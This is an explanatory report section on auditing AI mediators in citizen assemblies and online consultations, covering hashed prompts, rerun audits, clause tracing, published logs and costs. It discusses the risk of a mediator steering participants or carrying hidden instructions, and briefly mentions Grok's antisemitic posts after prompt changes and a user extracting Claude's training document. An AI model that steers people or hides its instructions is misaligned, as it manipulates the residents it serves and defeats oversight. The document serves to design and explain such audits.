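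A city's simplest option is to run an openly available model on a computer it controls and add the model file's hash to Friday's commitment. A few residents can then watch staff load the model and the prompt.

### What developers publish now

Google DeepMind released data and code from the Habermas Machine experiments. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a third-party guide, lists files of participants' final rankings and their comparisons between candidate statements, so outsiders can reanalyse those votes. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* explains that both of the machine's models are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla. DeepMind has not released Chinchilla, so outsiders can't repeat the original drafting, and anyone who uses another model is testing a different mediator.

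Polis is easier to check because its code and scoring formula are public. Anyone with the table of votes can recalculate the scores. But if a hosted language model then summarises the results, the public code is no longer enough for a full check.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), only two of the nine AI companies it covers, Anthropic and xAI, publish the system prompts of their own products. The institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) named the same two eight months earlier.

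Even these two publish an incomplete record. On its *System prompts* page, Anthropic publishes the core prompt that the Claude apps use in some chats with web search turned off, but it doesn't publish the versions for other chats. It keeps dated copies of the published prompt, so outsiders can track changes. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, used them to find a long new section on copyrighted material. But when he asked Claude about its tool for ending conversations, Claude described rules that were not in the published text.

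xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot, Grok, after two unauthorised changes to them. In July 2025, the company blamed antisemitic posts by Grok on a prompt that included a line Willison could not find in the published history. He thought xAI's manual process for updating the public copy was inadequate. In September 2026, xAI's page on the code-sharing site GitHub still dated the last update to 18 November 2025.

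These prompts are mostly for consumer apps, so organisers have less need of them. A mediator usually connects to the model through an API (a software interface), and the organiser or supplier writes its system prompt. However, xAI's collection includes text that the company adds to the start of API requests. Organisers should therefore ask every supplier whether the model's developer adds any instructions.

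Organisers can't rely on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to fill these gaps. Developers who sign it are asked to include the system prompt in a report on the model, but the code isn't legally binding. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed it without making their prompts public. The code also applies to model developers rather than to a city running an assembly, so the assembly's own rules have to require a log.

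### Rerunning the mediator

With a complete log, an auditor can give the mediator the same opinions again and see whether it usually produces a similar text. Suppose the winning statement at one table called the site "vacant public land", although nobody at the table had used that phrase. The audit has five steps:

1. Before the assembly, the panel of residents lists the main frames, such as vacant land, old hospital and open space, with a rule for telling them apart. The organiser includes this list in the hashed file.
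2. After the assembly, the auditor checks the file against the hash and confirms that the same model version is still available.
3. The auditor runs the drafting and the simulated election 200 times on the logged inputs, with the logged settings. Each run produces one winner.
4. Someone mixes the original statement in with the 200 new winners, and two people who don't know which one it is sort all 201 by frame. At 30 seconds each, this takes an hour and 40 minutes.
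5. The auditor counts how often the original statement's frame appears among the new winners.

If the vacant-land frame appears in 90 of the 200 reruns, the original statement was typical. If it appears in only 2, its true share of outputs is probably between 0.1% and 3.6%, and the choice of the original statement needs explaining.

There may be an innocent explanation. The Habermas Machine holds four simulated elections for each ballot, so a frame that wins 1% of elections would appear on about 4% of ballots. Residents may then have liked it, or a reviewer may have added the phrase. The auditor should be able to check both possibilities using the residents' rankings and the record of edits. If neither happened, the auditor has to consider a hidden instruction, a different model or a series of discarded runs.

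Rare results also become likely when there are many statements to check. Twenty tables and eight questions produce 160 statements. If each has a 1% chance of using a rare frame, there is an 80% chance that at least one will, so a losing bloc that searches them all will probably find one to complain about. Five or more statements with rare frames would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, and would be even more suspicious if they all favoured the same option.

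The panel has to define the frames in advance because almost any text is rare if the category is narrow enough. The phrase "vacant public land close to the station" might not appear in any of the 200 reruns, because the wording varies. If the original model is no longer available, rerunning the audit on its successor can't show what was normal for the original.

The auditor also needs to know how much the output varies by chance, which can depend on the hardware and the settings. The organiser should run the mediator 200 times on practice opinions before the assembly, and the auditor should repeat the runs later. If the vacant-land frame wins 40% of the practice runs the first time and 60% the second, something has changed, and the audit is unreliable. A gap of less than about 10 percentage points could be chance.

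The rerun audit can detect when a statement departs from the mediator's usual behaviour, but a mediator that is biased every time will pass it. If the mediator calls the site vacant land in 190 of 200 reruns, an original statement that does the same will look normal. The steering test is needed to judge whether the usual behaviour is fair.

### Tracing a clause to its sources

A resident may only want to know what happened to her own comment. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Wajdi Zaghouani proposes software that splits the group statement into short clauses and scores how closely each one resembles each participant's contribution. The software then removes the most likely sources and generates the text again, which Zaghouani calls knockout regeneration. If a clause about a nurse disappears when the software leaves out one resident's comment, that comment probably influenced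 the clause. Participants would see which contributions probably shaped each clause, with a confidence score.

Removing a source gives better evidence than similarity alone, since a clause can resemble a comment that had no effect on it. But the test can fail when people agree. If two residents both ask for a nurse, removing either comment may change nothing, so both will seem to have had no influence. The test also needs repeated runs because the output varies by chance. If a clause appears in 70% of runs with a comment and 40% without it, detecting the difference reliably takes about 40 runs of each kind. Testing all five opinions at a table would take 240 runs per statement.

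Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresents them, up to three times per round, with an explanation of no more than 100 words. Members of under-represented groups would get more challenges, about five each if their group makes up 6% of participants. After a challenge, the software would offer two or three other wordings. In Zaghouani's hypothetical example, 12 of 200 people discussing transport want wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 challenges the clause and picks a better version, and the software logs the change.

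The hospital assembly would have to simplify this. Three challenges from each of 100 residents could mean 300 per round, and the proposed four-hour target for reviewing a challenge is far longer than the 45 minutes available for an issue. One challenge per person would be more realistic. People at the table should also vote on the new wording, as they would on any other amendment, instead of having it take effect when one person selects it.

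Zaghouani states that the framework has no implementation results yet, so nobody knows whether it works in a real assembly. He estimates that a trial with about 750 people would cost $11,000 to $15,000. It is also unclear whether showing people the sources of each clause increases or reduces their trust. Greater trust wouldn't prove that the tracing was accurate, since people can prefer a mediator that is steering them.

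### Problems with publishing

A prompt doesn't show what the model learned in training. According to the Future of Life Institute, a user extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) on Claude's character from one version of the model. Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic and had been used in training, so it could influence the model without appearing in the system prompt. Only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, published detailed specifications of how their models should behave. An organiser should link to the specification if there is one, but the steering test is better evidence of what the model does, because a specification describes what the developer intended.

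Companies also withdraw hosted models, sometimes before anyone has asked for an audit. If the city doesn't run its own copy, the organiser can pay an auditor to rerun the model for a random sample of tables in the week after the assembly, and ask for a contract that keeps the version available for six months.

Publishing logs can expose participants, and the predicted rankings in them may assign a resident preferences she doesn't hold. Removing names may not be enough, because a resident who mentions taking two buses to dialysis could be identified from that detail. But redacting the detail changes the input, so a rerun from the published log might produce a different statement.

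The organiser therefore needs a redacted log for the public and a complete one for a trusted auditor. Each resident can receive a hash of her opinion, along with its random string, and use them to check that nobody altered her words in the auditor's copy. Zaghouani suggests letting participants choose who may see which contributions are theirs, and keeping less data after the deliberation. The organiser should keep the complete log until the deadline for requesting an audit.

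A recent evaluation shows how an auditor could test a company's model without either side revealing confidential material to the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment. The parties approved the code before the encrypted questions and the model entered the enclave, and only the institute decrypted and graded the results. An auditor could run residents' opinions through a hosted mediator in the same way, if the developer agreed.

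Publishing the prompt too early helps people game the mediator. If the mediator is told to give extra weight to health risks, supporters of every option will start citing health risks. By publishing a hash of the prompt first, the organiser can delay releasing the text without being able to change it unnoticed. The panel of residents could read the prompt on Friday and everyone else on Monday. However, most residents can't object to the wording until it has affected them, although they will have read a plain description of the mediator's aims before choosing the mediator. The delay also protects only one event, because the next assembly has to either reuse a prompt that people know or write a new one and pay for another steering test.

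Few participants will read the logs. With 64 drafts per table in each of two rounds, eight questions produce 20,480 drafts, or about 2.6 million words, which would take more than 170 hours to read. But one interested reader with the right software can be enough. Willison has a program that checks Anthropic's prompts once a day and uses another company's model to summarise the changes, because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions. The organiser should publish the log in a plain format that such programs can compare, and include a one-page count of how many drafts supported each option at each stage.

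Each resident should also get a private slip showing her opinion as the model received it, and the model's predicted ranking of the four finalists beside her actual ranking. She can check it in a minute or two, and she is best placed to notice if the model got her opinion wrong.

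## Combining the safeguards in one process

Few organisers will have time for all nine safeguards. The table compares them for the hospital assembly, with 100 residents and eight issues.

| Safeguard | Choice it limits | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves open | Cost | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on delegation | Issues, order of votes, number of rounds | A sequence of proposals that ends at a plan few people want | Misuse of the same powers by a person | 50 minutes for ten amendments; some good packages fail | The mediator rewrites every amendment before the vote |
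| Steering test | Drafting, selection, summaries | A consistent push towards one option | Shifts within the tolerance, and one-off faults | About $18,700, before the event | The report says only that no shift was significant |
| Right to strike a mediator | The model and its aim | A mediator that one bloc strongly distrusts | Faults that all the candidates share | 90 minutes, plus a test for each candidate | Most candidates run on the same model |
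| Issue list | Questions and grouping of comments | An option that never reaches a vote | Decisions that contradict one another | 90 minutes | The final list matches the organiser's first draft |
| Rotation | Order and description of options | Extra votes for whatever comes first | A description that nobody wrote | 32 minutes; nobody can say "the second one" | Most ballots have the same order |
| Competing mediators | Range of drafts | An omission by one mediator | An omission by all of them | 30 minutes, mostly reading | The drafts differ only in style |
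| Human review | Drafts and summaries | Invented or missing opinions | A reviewer with an agenda | 72 minutes | Reviewers miss most of the planted faults |
| Minority reports | Selection and summary | A losing view that vanishes from the record | An unfair decision, which a report can't reverse | 45 minutes; a less clear mandate | The mediator writes the reports |
| Published logs | Changes to prompts, models and drafts | A secret edit or rerun | A bias that is the same on every run | Staff time; some loss of privacy | The log leaves out discarded drafts |

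### How the safeguards affect one another

Rotating the wording and using rival mediators both give reviewers more to read. One reviewer needs 80 minutes to read the 40 statements that 20 tables produce on a question. With three wordings of each statement, the reading takes four hours, and if three rival mediators each produce those three wordings, it takes 12. Rotating only the order of the options avoids most of the extra work, because the reviewer reads each text once and staff check the orders with test ballots.

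Rival drafts also need a voting rule. Suppose the 100 residents rank drafts A, B and C as follows:

- 40 prefer A to B and B to C.
- 35 prefer C to B and B to A.
- 25 prefer B to C and C to A.

If each resident has one vote, A wins with 40. If the weakest draft is eliminated first, B drops out, its supporters move to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Under the Schulze method, B wins because it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing these rankings can therefore decide which draft wins.

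An open issue list can undo the stability that procedural limits provide. In the budget example, the assembly settled on £3 million for housing and £2 million for the clinic. If a resident then adds "How much should the city spend in total?" to the list, the assembly would choose £7 million and have to find a use for the extra £2 million. The new question mentions neither housing nor the clinic, so a ban on reopening decided questions might not cover it. The ban should cover any question whose answer could force a change to an earlier decision, unless three-quarters of the assembly want to consider it.

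Strikes leave fewer mediators to compete. Three blocs with one strike each can remove three model families, so a list of four might leave only one. To guarantee $r$ rivals, $k$ blocs with $s$ strikes each need a list of

$$n = ks + r$$

model families. Two rivals therefore require five families, or eight if each bloc has two strikes. Each extra candidate adds about $9,400 to the cost of testing. An organiser who can't find five families should probably keep the competition and drop the strikes, since a biased draft does less harm when residents can choose another one.

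Testing every combination of the six safeguards is not feasible. Each safeguard can be used or not, which makes 64 combinations, and with 208 groups of three per combination, a trial would need almost 40,000 people. Comparing the whole package with having no mediator is more realistic.

Publication lets outsiders check the other eight safeguards. Without a log, they can't tell whether the order of options rotated across ballots, whether rival mediators received the same documents, or whether a reviewer rejected every draft about the park. But publication can conflict with the secret ballot. If 40 people vote on four options and the organiser prints all 24 possible orders, only one or two people receive each version, so publishing the results by version could reveal how they voted. Using only four well-chosen orders would reduce this risk, because ten people would receive each version.

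### One evening with 40 people

Suppose 40 neighbours meet for three hours to decide how to use the hospital car park until building starts. Practitioners generally recommend groups of six to eight, according to a chapter of a 2026 OECD study (*Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*), so the neighbours could sit at five tables of eight.

The meeting should start with a five-minute vote on the rules and on whether to use an AI mediator. Writing down options and reading them out takes ten minutes. Each table then spends ten minutes checking its neighbour's draft against the opinions it is based on. Any two people can add a text to the ballot during a further five minutes, and dissenters have ten minutes to write a short report. These safeguards take 40 minutes, or 22% of the evening. Rotating the ballots adds no meeting time, and a staff member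 can publish the log the next day.

The organizers should drop strikes, competing mediators and a steering trial of their own. Such a trial would need about 30 times as many people as the meeting, but they can rely on another city's trial if it used the same model version and prompt. If no such trial exists, the mediator should only keep time and invite quiet people to speak, and a volunteer should write the statement. Forty opinions of 100 words each take about 20 minutes to read, so AI drafting saves little work at this size, and the safeguards it needs are hard to justify.

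### The assembly over four weekends

With six working hours a day, four weekends give the hospital assembly 48 hours. It can fit all nine safeguards into that time if it limits the most time-consuming ones. Each bloc gets one strike, two mediators compete instead of three, and only the two closest issues get a full debate.

| Activity | Minutes added |
|---|---|
| Adopting the rules, including the counting rule | 60 |
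| Voting on up to ten amendments | 50 |
| Private votes before and after each issue, to watch for steering | 32 |
| Choosing the mediators | 90 |
| Writing, merging and ranking the issue list | 90 |
| Reading and adding descriptions | 32 |
| Reading rival drafts and debating two issues | 30 |
| Reviewing another table's drafts | 72 |
| Writing minority reports | 45 |
| Checking the log's copy of each opinion | 16 |
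| **Total** | **517** |

The total is about eight hours and 40 minutes, or 18% of the assembly's time. This would not fit into a single weekend with six hours for decisions. The times for adopting the rules, choosing the mediators and making the issue list are rough guesses, and an inexperienced organiser may well need longer.

Staff also have to sample the discarded drafts, which takes about two hours per issue for each mediator, or 32 hours in all. The assembly does not need a separate reserve mediator, because either mediator can replace the other.

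The first weekend should cover the rules, the mediators and the issue list, and the second should cover the evidence. Drafting and review can follow on the third, and the final votes and minority reports on the fourth. The gaps between weekends give staff time to estimate costs, but they also let campaigns lobby members and let developers change a model. If the assembly meets every two weeks, the supplier has to keep the same version of the model available for at least six weeks, plus the time allowed for an audit.

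Four weekends is a lot to ask of people, but not excessive for eight issues. The OECD describes an assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, where 30 residents spent two weekends on youth homelessness alone.

### An online consultation with 10,000 people

In a large online consultation, participants write responses without ever meeting. A language model sorts the responses into themes for the council, and the list of themes becomes the agenda.

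The organiser should drop strikes, because online campaigns could easily form blocs to use them. A panel of about 30 people drawn by lot can choose the model and approve the themes. Rival drafts would give participants too much to read, but staff can run a second model on the same responses and compare the two lists of themes. The second run should cost very little. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, its Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in around two hours for £240.

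Human review is the main expense. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) reports that experts needed 22 hours to check those results. In a Scottish trial of the same tool, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response, according to Digital Government Hub. At that speed, 22 hours covers about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total, so the experts presumably checked a sample. Checking all 10,000 responses to one question would take 64 hours. A council can spare that time for an important decision. According to the OECD, a UK consultation with 30,000 responses typically occupies 25 analysts for three months.

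Checking each response against the AI's themes may not reveal a theme that is missing from the list, which was a weakness of Consult in the Scottish trial. The UK's Department for Transport has its reviewers focus on the list itself. This takes one to five hours per question, according to a report on the department's own tool quoted in Highways Magazine. Reviewers should also read a random sample of responses before they see the AI's themes. A sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one response on a given theme that 1% of participants raised.

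Automation bias is a risk here too. The Department for Transport compared its tool's output with separate human analysis and with reviewers' changes to that output. An organiser could copy the first comparison by giving some reviewers the responses without the AI's labels.

| Safeguard | Minutes per participant | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Participants check the theme the model gave their response | 1 | – |
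| The panel approves the list of themes | – | 5 |
| Staff read 299 random responses | – | 5 |
| Staff check every response against its themes | – | 64 |
| Participants read and sign minority reports | 2 | 4 |
| Staff remove personal details before publication | – | 42 |
| **Total** | **3** | **120** |

The last item assumes 15 seconds per response. In total, one question takes three weeks' work for one person, plus 500 hours of participants' time. If each minority report needed 200 signatures and each person could sign only one, there could be up to 50 reports. At 100 words each, they would take 25 minutes to read, so most participants would only skim them.

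An online consultation, unlike an assembly, is large enough to test for steering while it runs. If participants never talk to one another, the analysis can count them as individuals, so the organiser doesn't need thousands of groups. Suppose half of 10,000 participants see the AI's summary before a yes-or-no vote, and the other half see a random selection of responses. The organiser would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2.8 percentage points in the vote. The people who see the summary could still be steered during the test, but the council would know roughly by how much.

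### What organisers do now

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, produced with Bertelsmann Stiftung in 2026, is the most detailed survey of current practice. It covers 50 cases in 22 countries, found through desk research, and cautions that its findings do not generalise to other uses of AI in participation.

Bertelsmann Stiftung's policy brief of the same title (2026) counts 15 cases of "sense-making", which means sorting and summarising what people wrote. Nine cases used chatbots to answer questions, eight used translation, and four used AI to facilitate discussions. Full AI mediators are therefore rare, but sense-making, the most common use, already gives software influence over the agenda. The brief suggests using sense-making tools to help set the agenda before people deliberate.

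Almost two-thirds of the cases were pilots or one-off projects. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) similarly calls the wider field "diverse, fragmented, and boutique".

The OECD recommends audits, public registers of algorithms, and clear ways for people to complain. It cites the Dutch government's register, which lists algorithms and explains how to object to a decision that used one. It also wants governments to offer in-person or low-tech ways to take part. These recommendations overlap with testing, publication and the right to refuse AI, but they don't include rotation, strikes, rival mediators or minority reports. The OECD does warn that AI may silence minority views and that AI-written consensus statements may settle on "central options".

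The study also identifies a risk in depending on proprietary systems, whose code or data formats a single company controls. A government that can't move its data or connect other tools may find it hard to switch suppliers. The OECD advises buyers to insist on ownership of their data, a way out of the contract, and systems that work with other suppliers' products. It suggests considering open-source tools and models with published weights, but warns that the label "open-source AI" can mislead, because a developer may publish the code and withhold the training data.

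An open platform can also depend on a closed model. New York's participation website runs on the open-source platform Decidim but uses Google's AI for translation. *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reports that the Department for Transport built its tool on Google's Vertex AI platform and Gemini models. An audit that reran the tool would therefore depend on Google.

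Some of the study's figures need checking against the original sources. It says that the Habermas Machine improved consensus in a virtual assembly of 5,734 people, but 5,734 was the total number of participants in all the experiments. It also estimates that Consult could save 75,000 hours of work a year, whereas the UK government claims 75,000 days.

### Ten questions for an outside auditor

An auditor should be able to answer each question from the documents in brackets. If a document is missing, the answer counts as a failure.

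1. Did participants adopt the rules, including the counting rule and tie-break, before the mediator received any opinions? (Dated rules and the first log entry)
2. Does the hash of the published prompt, model version and settings match the one that participants received beforehand? (Information sheet and published file)
3. Did this version and prompt pass a steering test, with a tolerance that neither the supplier nor the council set? (Test report and the panel's dated decision)
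4. Could participants refuse to use AI, and how many voted to do so? (Record of the vote on the mediator)
5. Did every submitted statement reach the issue list, join a merger that its author could reject, or receive a published reason for its deletion? (Issue-list record)
6. Did each option come first on about the same number of ballots, and ahead of each rival equally often? (Totals for each ballot version)
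7. Did any option have support in the opinions or early drafts but disappear before the vote? (Count of opinions and drafts for each option at each stage)
8. How many planted faults did reviewers catch, and did every concern they raised receive a written answer? (Review record)
9. Did every dissent with enough signatures appear beside the group statement, in words its signatories approved? (Signature totals, approved texts and final report)
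10. Does a recount of the simulated elections and the final vote give the same winners? (Predicted rankings and anonymous ballots)

An auditor can't answer most of these questions from a public register. The UK government's entry for DSIT's consultation tool, *Consult*, describes the software and its expected benefits, but the auditor needs records from the consultation being audited.

The process should fail outright if the hashes don't match, or if a recount produces a different winner and nobody can explain why. Other failures may have an innocent explanation, which the organiser should give in writing. A small meeting may leave out some safeguards, but its rules must list the omissions and the reasons for them before anyone submits an opinion. Otherwise, an organiser who disliked the early results could decide halfway through that there was no time for minority reports.
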